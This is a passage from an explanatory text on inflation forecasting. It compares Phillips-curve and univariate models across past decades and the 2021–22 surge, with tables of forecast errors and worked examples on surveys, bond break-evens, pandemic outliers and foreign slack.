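When unemployment keeps reaching new lows in a boom, the recession gap is zero and the forecast is the same as the UC-SV model's, so the recession-gap model could not repeat the unemployment model's error of the later 1990s. For core PCE inflation, its relative RMSE was 0.85 in the 1980s and 0.79 in the 1990s, when its RMSE was 0.36 points against 0.45 for the benchmark. However, Stock and Watson designed the gap in 2010, when they already knew that the boom had not raised inflation.

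In 2000–2010 the relative RMSE was 1.20, mostly because of 2004. Unemployment was slow to fall after the 2001 recession, so the model predicted lower inflation, but core PCE inflation rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. Federal Reserve officials blamed energy costs and a weaker dollar. Stock and Watson lean towards this explanation, yet they estimate that energy prices had no effect on core inflation between 1995 and 2006.

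The model did slightly better than UC-SV in the 2008–2009 recession, but it predicted the fall in core inflation too late. Core inflation fell fastest between the third quarters of 2008 and 2009. Forecasts for that period were made a year earlier, before unemployment had risen much, so they missed the fall.

In August 2010 the model predicted that core PCE inflation would fall further, from 1.5 percent to about 1 percent by the third quarter of 2011. Stock and Watson later wrote that the model had captured the modest disinflation after 2007. That is fair for the slump as a whole, but the further fall predicted in 2010 did not happen, and core PCE inflation was about 1.6 percent by the third quarter of 2011.

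Because the window covers only 12 quarters, the recession gap can also shrink while unemployment is still high. In the last quarter of 2011, unemployment was 8.6 percent, but the lowest rate in the window was 8.3 percent, from early 2009. The recession gap was therefore just 0.3 points, while a NAIRU of 5.2 percent would give an unemployment gap of 3.4 points. As a result, the model stopped predicting disinflation at about the right time. One could read this as a NAIRU that rises after a long slump, but Stock and Watson take no position on that.

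### The direction of inflation and the size of the change

Stock simulated inflation in 2008–2010 with three measures of slack, using the actual path of unemployment and Phillips curves estimated on 1985–2007 data. One measure was the recession gap for people out of work for less than 27 weeks. These short-term unemployed may matter more for wages because the long-term unemployed spend less time looking for jobs. Short-term unemployment also rose less than usual in this recession. The table gives four-quarter inflation in the last quarter of 2010, in percent.

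| Inflation measure | Actual | Unemployment minus CBO's NAIRU | Recession gap | Recession gap, short-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core CPI | 0.63 | −1.05 | −0.86 | −0.31 |
| Median CPI | 0.61 | 0.27 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Core PCE deflator | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Headline CPI | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 0.75 |

Forecasts of median CPI and core PCE inflation were less accurate with the ordinary recession gap than with the CBO-based gap. Short-term unemployment helped most for core CPI, but the forecast was still almost a percentage point too low.

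All three core CPI forecasts, and Ball and Mazumder's forecast of −4.3 percent, correctly predicted that inflation would fall from its late-2007 rate of 2.3 percent. But the predicted falls ranged from 2.6 to 6.6 points, and the actual fall was 1.7. Averages over past recessions are not much more precise. Stock and Watson estimate that core PCE inflation fell by an average of 0.37 points for each one-point rise in unemployment, with a standard error of 0.13. Two standard errors either way would put the average fall in inflation from a 5-point rise in unemployment between about half a point and 3 points, and a single recession can differ from the average.

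Multivariate models could even get the direction of inflation wrong. Ball and Mazumder found that a New Keynesian Phillips curve that measured firms' costs by labour's share of income predicted rising inflation in 2008–2010. The recession gap had the wrong sign in 2004. From the end of 2010 to the end of 2015, unemployment fell from 9.3 to 5.0 percent, while annual core CPI inflation stayed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent. A forecaster who ignored unemployment and predicted 2 percent every year would never have missed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

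## Which kind did better when inflation surged after 2020?

US consumer prices rose by 7.0 percent in 2021 and 6.5 percent in 2022, after a decade in which inflation averaged less than 2 percent. Inflation then fell to 3.4 percent in 2023 and 2.9 percent in 2024, while unemployment stayed close to 4 percent. Neither kind of model predicted the rise. Some multivariate models did better than univariate ones as inflation fell, but Phillips curves that relied on unemployment mostly did not.

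The table shows forecasts of December-to-December CPI inflation, made with the same simple methods used earlier for the 1970s. Here the NAIRU is 4.5 percent, and the coefficient on unemployment is −0.2 to allow for a flatter Phillips curve. Both numbers are illustrative. The fifth column gives a constant forecast equal to the Federal Reserve's inflation goal.

| Year | Unemployment, previous December | Atkeson–Ohanian forecast | Forecast with unemployment | Constant forecast | Actual inflation |
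|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 2023 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Including unemployment moved the forecast away from actual inflation in all five years, because unemployment was high just before inflation surged and low while inflation was falling. With this NAIRU, any negative coefficient on unemployment would have had the same effect. The constant forecast was far too low in 2021 and 2022, but its error for 2023 was less than half that of the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast.

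### Forecasts made during the rise

*Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* (Peneva, Rudd and Villar, 2025) compares the staff's forecasts with actual inflation. In March 2021 the staff expected core PCE inflation of 2.2 percent that year and about 2 percent in each of the next two years. They raised the 2021 forecast to 3.1 percent in July and 4.0 percent in October, but the actual rate was 4.6 percent. In January 2022 they forecast 2.8 percent for that year, and by March they had raised the forecast to 3.8 percent. The actual rate was about 5 percent.

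The staff had warned that inflation might exceed their forecast, but their warnings were much too mild. In March 2021 they prepared a scenario with significantly greater inflationary pressure, in which headline PCE inflation was 2.4 percent by the end of 2022, compared with the actual figure of 6 percent.

Some of these errors came from the covariates, because the staff underestimated energy and import prices and expected more people to return to work than did. Peneva and colleagues tested how much this mattered by feeding the actual paths of the unemployment gap, import prices and energy prices from 2020 on into a linear Phillips curve estimated on 1988–2019. Even with this information, the model predicted only a small part of the rise in core inflation.

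Andriantomanga (2023), in *The Role of Survey-Based Expectations in Real-Time Forecasting of US Inflation*, found that models that added survey expectations were less accurate than a one-lag AR model during the pandemic, although they were more accurate on average over 2000–2022.

### Explaining the surge afterwards

Economists have had more success explaining the surge than they had forecasting it. In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2025) found that most of the surge came from shocks to prices given wages, and that tight labour markets contributed little at first but had longer-lasting effects. They estimated their equations on data from 1990 to the start of the pandemic, then simulated 2020 to early 2023 using the actual shocks to energy prices, food prices and shortages.

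A forecaster would have had to predict those shocks. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) point out that most economists, and traders in commodity futures, did not foresee how much commodity prices would rise or for how long. Part of the model's fit is also arithmetic, because it explains headline inflation. If energy is 7 percent of spending and its price rises 30 percent, headline inflation goes up by 2.1 points even if no other prices change. A model that takes energy prices as given gets those 2.1 points right automatically. The Federal Reserve staff's exercise was harder in this respect because it covered only core inflation.

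Measures of supply disruption have a further weakness, because nobody could have estimated the effect of a worldwide shortage from data in which none had occurred. Bernanke and Blanchard use the number of Google searches for "shortages", which hardly varied before 2020. Peneva and colleagues report that the coefficients on this measure are not statistically significant even when the data include the pandemic. Another measure, by Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prachi Mishra, gets 95 percent of its variation from energy and used car prices, which are themselves hard to forecast.

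### Vacancies and a curve that bends

Unemployment may also have been the wrong measure of the labour market. The unemployment rate was about 3.6 percent in both late 2019 and March 2022, but the number of vacancies per unemployed worker had risen from roughly 1.2 to 2. A model that used only unemployment could not account for how much harder employers were competing for workers in 2022.

*Beveridgean Phillips Curve* (2024) argues that inflation is roughly linear in this vacancy ratio and therefore curved in unemployment. The curvature comes from the Beveridge curve, the tendency of vacancies to fall as unemployment rises. If the vacancy and unemployment rates, in percent, always multiplied to 20, a fall in unemployment from 8 to 7 percent would raise the ratio from 0.31 to 0.41. A fall from 4 to 3 percent would raise it about ten times as much, from 1.25 to 2.22. If the Beveridge curve shifts,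 as it did in the pandemic, the relation between unemployment and inflation shifts too.

The vacancy ratio would still have improved the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts only slightly. When Peneva and colleagues replaced the unemployment gap with this ratio in their Phillips curve, predicted inflation was 0.15 percentage points higher for 2021 and 0.45 points higher for 2022. The two measures had moved closely together before the pandemic, so the earlier data provide little evidence about which one matters more when they diverge.

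A larger effect requires a Phillips curve that becomes steeper in a tight labour market. In *It's Baaack* (2023), Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed such a curve, with a bend where there is one vacancy per unemployed worker. Forecasters in early 2021 had little recent evidence of a bend, because the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers had been below 1 from 2001 to 2017 and only modestly above it in 2018 and 2019, when inflation stayed near 2 percent. The Federal Reserve's staff added a steeper section to the curve in their March 2021 forecast, based mainly on data for metropolitan areas. Those data suggested only a moderate bend, so the staff still forecast inflation close to 2 percent.

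Economists still disagree about whether the bend exists, as Vansteenberghe (2026) describes in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier found the evidence "very fragile". In data for metropolitan areas, the bend disappears once they allow for changes that affect all areas at once. In national data, it survives only if they measure expected inflation by experts' forecasts. Ricardo Reis finds that a smaller bend remains. Bernanke and Blanchard tested for a steeper response of wages when the vacancy ratio is above 1 and found none.

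The euro area evidence is also divided. One study finds that the curve steepened temporarily in 2021–22 after a long flat period. Another, covering 168 regions, finds a bend that effectively disappears with controls for country-specific changes. A third, on 18 countries, finds a much steeper curve in tight labour markets but attributes most of the surge to other causes. These studies estimate the curve's slope and do not test forecasts, so even if they agreed, we would not know whether a bent curve could have predicted the surge.

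### Which forecasts predicted the fall?

In 2022, standard Phillips curves implied that inflation would stay high unless unemployment rose a lot. *Misled by the Phillips Curve* (Mui, 2023) examined two 2022 papers, one by Domash and Summers and the other by Ball, Leigh and Mishra. Both forecast high inflation if unemployment stayed low. Unemployment stayed low, but inflation fell. Mui works for Employ America, an advocacy group, but his main point is easy to check against the table above.

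The Federal Reserve's staff forecast the fall in inflation much better than the rise. In July 2022 they forecast that headline PCE inflation had peaked in June and would drop by 4.9 percentage points by the end of 2024, with unemployment up by only 0.8 points. Inflation fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by 0.5 points. The staff assumed that long-run expectations would stay near 2 percent and that the shocks would fade as supply recovered. As a small hedge, they let their estimate of trend inflation respond to the surge, but it never went above 2.3 percent, far below the peak of the real-time UC-SV trend for the CPI.

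The return to a normal level seems to have mattered more than the choice between univariate and multivariate models, since it also helped the AR model with a fixed average.

Bent Phillips curves gave a more hopeful outlook than straight ones because, on the steep section, a small loosening of the labour market lowers inflation a lot. Benigno and Eggertsson concluded in 2023 that suitable policy could bring inflation down without a significant recession. Inflation did fall without one, but it had already been falling for months when they reached that conclusion.

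A different nonlinear model gave a less optimistic forecast. In January 2023, *Post-COVID Inflation Dynamics: Higher for Longer* (Verbrugge and Zaman, 2023) used it to assess the Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection that core PCE inflation would be 2.1 percent in late 2025. Core inflation was still close to 3 percent at the end of 2025. But the policymakers' projection also had unemployment rising to 4.6 percent by the end of 2023, which did not happen, and new tariffs pushed up goods prices in 2025. The less optimistic forecast may therefore have turned out right partly for reasons the model did not include.

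### Individual prices in Britain

The most detailed forecasting test of these years uses the individual prices behind the British CPI. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao, Hazell, Lei and Lian forecast the monthly change in the CPI from 1 to 24 months ahead. Their data contain about 90,000 prices a month from 1996 to 2024, such as the price of a large sliced white loaf at one shop.

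The products on sale change over time, so the researchers summarise each month's prices in 11 categories of spending. For each category, they record the share of prices that did not change, and the average and nine percentiles of the changes. The model uses 12 months of these 11 statistics for each category, which gives 11 × 11 × 12 = 1,452 covariates, plus indicators for the month of the year. The researchers use gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

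Their univariate benchmark is demanding because each month they use whichever of 64 seasonal models or the average of the last 12 months has forecast best over the latest four years. They choose the price model's settings in the same way and estimate both models on the latest ten years of data. A third model applies the same trees to 36 economic series, including wages, rents, exchange rates, commodity prices and measures of labour-market slack.

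The table gives mean absolute errors, which are the average size of the errors regardless of sign, in percentage points of monthly inflation.

| Months ahead | Univariate, 2015–19 | Individual prices, 2015–19 | Economic series, 2015–19 | Univariate, 2020–24 | Individual prices, 2020–24 | Economic series, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.392 | 0.358 | 0.361 |
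| 6 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.427 | 0.340 | 0.422 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.188 | 0.424 | 0.416 | 0.466 |
| 18 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.474 | 0.470 | 0.430 |
| 24 | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.581 | 0.427 | 0.411 |

Before 2020 the univariate model was more accurate than the price model at all 24 horizons, and the price model's errors were about 25 percent larger on average. From 2020 the price model was more accurate at 23 of the 24 horizons, with errors about 13 percent smaller on average. Neither model predicted the rise of 2021–22 a year ahead. The price model's gains came while inflation was falling, when it predicted a gradual decline and the univariate model predicted that inflation would stay high. As inflation settled towards the end of 2024, the univariate model became more accurate again.

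The largest gains, of 26 to 39 percent, are at horizons of 21 to 24 months. Much of this improvement comes from a jump in the benchmark's error, from 0.47 points at 20 months to 0.65 at 21, while the price model's error hardly changes. Without those four horizons, the average gain is about 9 percent.

Much of the advantage did not depend on individual prices. The model with 36 economic series was also worse than the univariate model at every horizon before 2020, and then better at 19 of 24 horizons, by 10.5 percent on average. After 2020, the price model was more accurate than the 36-series model at 14 horizons and less accurate at 10. So ordinary economic data also helped in Britain, though the data included food and energy prices as well as activity.

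When Chen and her co-authors added the price model to a combination of the other two forecasts, the size of the price changes and the month indicators helped improve the forecast, but the share of unchanged prices contributed essentially nothing. Theories of price-setting suggest that this share should be informative after a large shock, because if changing a price is costly, firms put up with small shocks but many of them reprice after a large one.

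It is hard to know how far to trust this result because the data contain only one surge. A statistical test gives evidence that the price model beat the univariate model during at least one stretch of 6 to 12 months (p = 0.041), but not that it was better over 2007–2024 as a whole.

### How the pandemic distorts the coefficients

Extreme quarters can also damage later forecasts, because regression squares the errors and so gives them great influence. Take a regression of the change in inflation, y, on the unemployment gap, x, without a constant:

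coefficient = sum of xy / sum of x²

Suppose a model regresses the change in inflation (y) on the unemployment gap (x), and that 40 ordinary quarters with a typical gap of 1.5 points give a coefficient of −0.2. The sum of x² is then 40 × 2.25 = 90, and the sum of xy is −18. In the second quarter of 2020, US unemployment averaged 13 percent, 8.5 points above a NAIRU of 4.5 percent. If inflation rises by 3 points, this quarter adds about 72 to the sum of x² and 25.5 to the sum of xy. This single quarter changes the coefficient to 7.5/162, or about +0.05, so the model now predicts that high unemployment raises inflation.

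The surge can also distort the estimates in univariate models. Suppose 40 ordinary quarterly changes in inflation have a variance of 1, and that 40 percent of each change reverses in the next quarter, giving a coefficient of −0.4. Inflation then rises by 4 points in each of the next two quarters and stays there. The sum of the products of successive changes goes from −16 to zero, which makes the coefficient zero as well. The model will now forecast that every jump is permanent. This may be one reason univariate models overpredicted inflation in 2023. A ten-year rolling sample will contain the surge until about 2032.

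The simplest remedy is to stop the estimation sample before the pandemic, as Peneva and colleagues and Bernanke and Blanchard did for the simulations above. A forecaster can also drop the extreme quarters or give each its own dummy variable, as Gordon did for price controls. A gentler method is to assume that the errors had a larger variance in those quarters and weight them less. If the variance in the second quarter of 2020 was 25 times the normal one, dividing that quarter's contributions by 25 gives

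(−18 + 1.02) / (90 + 2.89) = −0.18

This is close to the original coefficient. UC-SV models with an outlier adjustment use a similar idea, which works well for a single strange quarter but is less useful for a two-year surge, because a long run of high inflation looks much more like a change in the trend.

All these remedies discard information. The surge provides most of the modern evidence on very tight labour markets and large supply shocks. A forecaster who removes it keeps the model's coefficients suited to normal times but can no longer estimate whether the Phillips curve is nonlinear.

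### Tests published in 2026

Phillips curves still do not reliably beat univariate models when the data include the surge. Bargman and colleagues forecast US core PCE inflation with 3,968 combinations of covariates, using data up to the first quarter of 2025. Without a correction for correlated errors, only 4 percent of the conventional Phillips curves beat all the univariate benchmarks eight quarters ahead. Their version, which merges the covariates into one measure of price pressure, did so in 45 percent of cases. But the gains were small. For every method and horizon, at most 3 percent of the combinations reduced the mean squared error by 10 percent or more relative to an IMA(1,1), and none was significantly better at the 5 percent level.

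The best-ranked combinations did reasonably well in 2021–2023 but less consistently in other years. Bargman and colleagues warn that choosing models by their long-run squared error may favour those that suit a crisis. Because errors are squared, one error of 5 points counts as much as 100 errors of half a point, so a model can rank first because of a few quarters during the surge and still be a poor choice afterwards.

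Even a multivariate model may rely heavily on past inflation. In a Canadian test, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) breaks down a machine-learning model's one-month-ahead forecasts into the contribution of each variable. The latest three months of inflation were the largest contributor in June 2018, September 2020 and June 2022, the last of these near the peak of the surge.

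## Do expectations and trade add what domestic activity does not?

A multivariate model can use people's expectations of inflation, or prices and economic activity abroad, instead of unemployment or an output gap. From the mid-1980s until the pandemic, professional forecasters predicted US consumer price inflation more accurately than almost all statistical models, but they badly underestimated it in 2021 and 2022. Exchange rates, import prices and foreign activity have been poor predictors of US inflation. The average inflation rate of other rich countries looks more useful, at least for smaller economies.

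### Three ways to use a survey

American researchers mostly use three surveys of expected inflation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed has run it since 1990. Each quarter it asks economists to predict inflation for the current quarter and the next four. The Livingston survey polls economists in industry, government and universities every June and December. The University of Michigan asks households every month how much they expect prices to change over the next year. Researchers normally use the median answer.

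One equation covers the main ways to use these answers:

inflation next quarter = c + a × inflation now + b × survey forecast + error

If a and c are zero and b is one, the forecast equals the survey. If c is zero and a and b sum to one, the survey gives the level inflation returns to. In the second case, forecasters use a long-run survey, which asks about inflation five or ten years ahead.

The third way is to treat the survey as an ordinary covariate and estimate all three coefficients. This can correct a survey whose answers are usually too high or too slow to change, but it also adds estimation error.

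### Surveys against models

Surveys were the most accurate of the four kinds of forecast that Ang and colleagues compared. For headline CPI inflation a year ahead, the SPF had an RMSE 0.78 times that of the ARMA(1,1) model in the test that began at the end of 1985, compared with 0.98 for the Phillips curve with GDP growth. In the test that began ten years later, the SPF and the Michigan survey both had a relative RMSE of 0.86, even though the Michigan survey's respondents are ordinary consumers. The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast, which assumes that the past year's inflation will continue, was less accurate than all three surveys for the headline CPI. This is evidence against the possibility, which Ang and colleagues considered, that households simply make the same assumption.

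The surveys did worse than the ARMA model for the PCE deflator, which is unsurprising because respondents forecast the CPI. A univariate model that switches between periods of more and less persistent inflation also had a slightly lower RMSE than the surveys for the headline CPI after 1995.

Ang and colleagues used estimated coefficients to correct each survey for its past bias, but this made the forecasts less accurate for all three CPI measures. They also estimated the best weights for combining the SPF with the leading model from each of the other categories. The SPF's weight was about 0.8 for the CPI measures, so the models added little.

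The surveys had not always been so accurate, though only the Livingston survey goes back far enough to check. Its RMSE was 2.32 points in 1960–1985, 5 percent larger than the ARMA model's, and 0.90 points in 1986–2002, 21 percent smaller than the model's. Forecasters may have recognized that inflation had become steadier before the models' estimates reflected it. Re-estimating the models on only the latest ten years of data improved their forecasts, especially for core CPI and PCE inflation, but the surveys still forecast the CPI more accurately. Ang and colleagues warned that the surveys' advantage might not last once the models' estimates had adjusted to the change.

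### A path from current inflation to the long run

Faust and Wright tested a forecast that uses only two numbers from a survey. This forecast, called a glide path, starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves smoothly to its long-run forecast. It was about as accurate as the survey's own forecasts and at least as accurate as the statistical models.

Clark (2018), in *Inflation, Trends, and Long-Run Expectations*, a memo for the Federal Reserve's policymakers, gives an equation from Faust and Wright that produces such a path:

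forecast h quarters ahead = L + 0.46ʰ × (N − L)

Here L is the long-run survey forecast and N is the latest inflation rate, or an estimate for the current quarter. The forecast starts at N and moves toward L, with 46 percent of the gap remaining after each quarter. Faust and Wright took the 0.46 from an AR model of inflation in 1947–1959, so they did not choose it to suit the years they tested. If N is 6 percent and L is 2 percent, the forecast path is as follows.

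| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (percent) | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

With a current-quarter estimate of 6 percent and a long-run forecast of 2 percent, forecast inflation averages 2.8 percent over the next four quarters. Raising the current-quarter estimate to 7 percent would raise that average by only 0.2 points, while raising the long-run forecast to 3 percent would raise it by 0.8 points. An error in the long-run forecast therefore changes the year-ahead forecast about four times as much as an equal error in the current-quarter estimate.

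### Does a survey win count as a multivariate win?

A model that uses a survey of expectations is multivariate by definition. But its success doesn't show that an equation with unemployment or oil prices would have worked, since respondents can use any data they like and then depart from their models' forecasts. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), special surveys by the European Central Bank found that most of the professional forecasters it surveys combine models with judgement.

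Respondents may also have newer data, because they answer the SPF in the middle of the quarter, when they have seen consumer prices for its first month and can follow petrol prices daily. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2010), in *Predicting Inflation*, compared the SPF with two univariate forecasts of quarterly CPI inflation from late 1995 to early 2010. One repeats the latest quarter's rate, and the other uses the median rate of the last 20 quarters. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points at an annual rate.

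| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters after the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| Median of the last 20 quarters | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| Latest quarter's rate | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) was far more accurate than the latest inflation rate at every horizon. It was clearly more accurate than the median inflation rate of the last five years only for the current quarter, so a forecaster who needed inflation a year ahead could have used that median instead.

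Newer data cannot explain the surveys' success in the comparison by Ang and colleagues, because the models had more recent data than the survey respondents. The models used inflation for the whole quarter in which the forecast was made, while SPF respondents had to answer halfway through it. Livingston respondents mostly did not have the May or November CPI when they answered in June or December.

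A more likely explanation is that the surveys tracked the trend of inflation well. Long-run survey forecasts change slowly. In Andriantomanga's data for 1992 to mid-2022, the SPF's ten-year forecast of CPI inflation averaged 2.56 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 points. Actual quarterly inflation averaged 2.46 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.23 points. The survey forecast was therefore close to inflation on average, but the correlation between the two was just 0.14, so it was a poor guide to individual quarters. According to Clark, forecasts that use a trend from surveys have been about as accurate as those that use a trend estimated from past inflation.

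If surveys mostly track the trend in inflation, their success is weak evidence for multivariate models, because a univariate model can also estimate a trend. However, a simple median of past inflation tracks the trend only when the trend hardly moves, as in 1995–2010. At the end of 1982, the median of the previous five years' inflation rates was 9.0 percent, but inflation in 1983 was 3.8 percent. People can also revise their long-run expectations as soon as a central bank announces a target, before inflation has changed.

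Forecasts from methods with similar average accuracy can still differ at any one time. Clark reports that in January 2018, Faust and Wright's equation predicted that PCE inflation would return to 2 percent by the end of 2019. A more flexible model, which estimates the trend from both inflation and surveys, predicted a return to slightly or modestly below 2 percent.

### When long-run expectations are wrong

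A glide-path forecast includes most of any error in the long-run survey. Clark notes that Faust and Wright's equation overpredicted inflation for much of the decade before 2018. Errors averaged only about three-quarters of a percentage point for headline PCE inflation after 1990, but in the years before the memo the forecasts had little correlation with actual inflation. They were accurate mainly because inflation stayed close to its average, and they were little help in predicting which years would be higher or lower.

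Jonas Fisher, Leonardo Melosi and Sebastian Rast found that professionals' long-run inflation forecasts overreact to news and have persistent, predictable errors, according to Central Banking's *Professional long-run inflation forecasts are flawed*.

The euro area had a problem similar to the one Clark describes. Bańbura and Bobeica used long-run inflation forecasts collected by Consensus Economics as the trend in a Phillips curve. This improved forecasts in most of 1994–2018, but not in the years of low inflation after the sovereign debt crisis, when inflation stayed below the long-run forecasts. A weighted average of past inflation worked as the trend in more of the sample because it fell along with inflation.

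In 2021 Marta Bańbura, Danilo Leiva-León and Jan-Oliver Menz tested a wide range of euro area inflation models on real-time data for 2001–2019. Adding professional forecasters' expectations made the models more accurate on average, though the gains were usually small. Adding expectations from households, firms or financial markets did not systematically improve accuracy.

Surveys also improve American forecasts only modestly. Andriantomanga put long-run surveys into VARs for inflation and expected inflation, with and without an error-correction term, which makes next quarter's change in inflation depend on the gap between inflation and expected inflation. If the term's coefficient is −0.3, inflation is 5 percent and expected inflation is 2.5 percent, the term lowers next quarter's forecast by 0.75 percentage points. At short horizons, the models' forecast errors were 2 to 7 percent smaller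 than those of a one-lag AR model, a fairly weak benchmark.

### Why bond markets do worse than surveys

Investors lose money if they misjudge inflation, so bond prices ought to contain good forecasts of it. The US Treasury sells ordinary bonds and, since 1997, bonds whose payments rise with the CPI. The difference between their yields is called break-even inflation, because at that inflation rate both bonds earn the same. But expected inflation is only one part of it:

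break-even inflation = expected inflation + inflation risk premium − liquidity premium

The inflation risk premium is the extra yield that investors want on ordinary bonds in case inflation is higher than they expect. The liquidity premium is the extra yield they want on inflation-protected bonds, which are harder to sell quickly. If investors expect inflation of 2.3 percent and the two premiums are 0.3 and 0.8 points, break-even inflation is 2.3 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 1.8 percent. When it falls, a forecaster cannot tell whether investors expect less inflation or just want bonds they can sell easily. In late 2008, ten-year break-even inflation fell close to zero, although professional forecasters still expected inflation of about 2.5 percent a year over the next decade.

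Faust and Wright considered using this measure, but Clark reports that they judged it too distorted by the premiums to be useful for forecasting. Clark adds that the data do not go back far enough for a long test.

Older studies forecast inflation using the term spread, the difference between yields on long-term and short-term government debt. The spread also reflects expected changes in real interest rates, so it is an even less direct measure of expected inflation. In the comparison by Ang and colleagues, all three models that relied on the term spread did worse than the ARMA model for every inflation measure. The level of the short-term interest rate was more useful, mainly for core CPI inflation. More elaborate models, which rule out risk-free profits from trading bonds of different maturities, still had higher RMSEs than the ARMA model.

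Bond investors did not foresee the pandemic surge in inflation either. Five-year break-even inflation was about 2.5 percent in March 2021, but consumer prices rose by an average of 4.5 percent a year in 2021–2025.

### The surveys' advantage reversed in 2021

In the first quarter of 2021, SPF respondents expected CPI inflation of 2.2 percent over the next year, but it was 7.3 percent. By the third quarter they had raised their forecast only to 2.8 percent, and inflation over the following year was 8.1 percent. Montes-Galdón compared forecasts from twelve SPF surveys with univariate forecasts made at the same dates. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points for average inflation over the next twelve months.

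| Forecast | Surveys from early 2021 to mid-2022 | Surveys from mid-2022 to late 2023 | All twelve surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |
| AR with twelve monthly lags | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| UC-SV | 2.82 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Atkeson–Ohanian | 3.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 |

The SPF was the least accurate forecast in the first six surveys and by far the most accurate in the last six. A glide path would produce the same pattern, as the constant forecast of 2 percent did. Over all twelve surveys, the SPF was more accurate than the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast and less accurate than the other two. This ranking comes from a single episode, and a different starting date would change it.

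The reversal is clearer in results for single quarters. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) reports the SPF's RMSE for headline CPI inflation relative to that of a four-lag AR model, as part of a wider test of machine-learning models.

| Quarters ahead | 2007–2019 | 2021 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The survey did worst at the shortest horizon, even though experts usually have their largest advantage there. This is probably because the AR model started from the latest high figures, so its short-term forecasts rose quickly, while the professionals kept expecting inflation to fall back soon. At the four-quarter horizon, the professionals' errors while inflation rose roughly balanced the AR model's errors while it fell. The later period has only 17 quarters, so these ratios are imprecise.

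The professionals forecast the rest of the economy better than they forecast inflation. Goulet Coulombe finds that, among the forecasts he compared, only the SPF did not predict a recession after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022. Households and the Federal Reserve's policymakers also forecast inflation poorly. The Chicago Fed found that the average errors of these two groups and of professional forecasters were about three times larger in 2020–24 than before the pandemic.

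### Import prices, exchange rates and oil

A weaker dollar makes imports more expensive, which lets American producers who compete with them charge more too. Forecasters need to know whether this effect is large enough to be worth estimating.

Suppose imports make up 10 percent of what Americans buy, and import prices rise by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent fall in the dollar. A 10 percent fall then raises consumer prices by 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.3 percent. If the dollar typically moves by 6 percent in a year, its typical effect on inflation is 0.18 percentage points. Clark puts the RMSE of year-ahead forecasts of headline PCE inflation since 1990 at 1.2 points, so the exchange rate would account for about 2 percent of the squared error (0.18²/1.2²). Four extra coefficients estimated on 128 quarters of data have to remove at least 3 percent of the squared error to offset their estimation error,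 by the earlier formula. Adding the exchange rate would therefore make the forecast slightly worse, even though the dollar affects prices.

In Stock and Watson's tests, models with exchange rates often forecast US inflation far less accurately than the UC-SV model. Estimation error alone is too small to explain the gap, but the relation between exchange rates and inflation may also have been unstable. The dollar has floated only since 1973, and its large rise and fall in the 1980s dominates estimates from the early part of the sample. If firms later passed on less of each change in import costs, those estimates would have been too high.

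According to Clark's summary of the wider research, models that leave out import prices and measures of activity typically forecast inflation better than models that include them, although many indicators have improved forecasts for a while. The supply shock terms in Gordon's model, which include import prices, have had similarly mixed results.

In the euro area, Bańbura and Bobeica found that external variables did not improve Phillips curve forecasts. They accept that foreign supply shocks explain a considerable part of past inflation, but suggest that the external variables are themselves hard to forecast. The inflation measure they forecast excludes energy prices, so the test covers only the indirect effects of oil, such as higher transport costs.

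Oil has its largest direct effect on inflation through petrol prices, which follow the price of crude within weeks. Much of the effect of a jump in oil prices therefore falls in the quarter when the forecaster sees it. Knowing the current oil price helps to set the starting point of a glide path, and probably explains part of the SPF's large advantage there. For the year ahead, the forecaster mostly needs to know where oil prices will go next.

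### Foreign slack

If firms compete worldwide, spare capacity abroad might hold down prices at home even when the domestic economy is booming. A Phillips curve can allow for this with a second gap:

inflation = past inflation terms + b × domestic output gap + d × foreign output gap + error

The foreign gap is usually an average of trading partners' output gaps, weighted by how much a country trades with each. Suppose the coefficient on the domestic gap, b, is 0.1 and the coefficient on the foreign gap, d, is 0.2. If the domestic gap is 2 percent and the foreign gap is −1 percent, the two effects cancel out, and a forecaster who looked only at the domestic gap would predict too much inflation. This could explain why domestic Phillips curves did so badly in the 1990s, when trade was growing fast.

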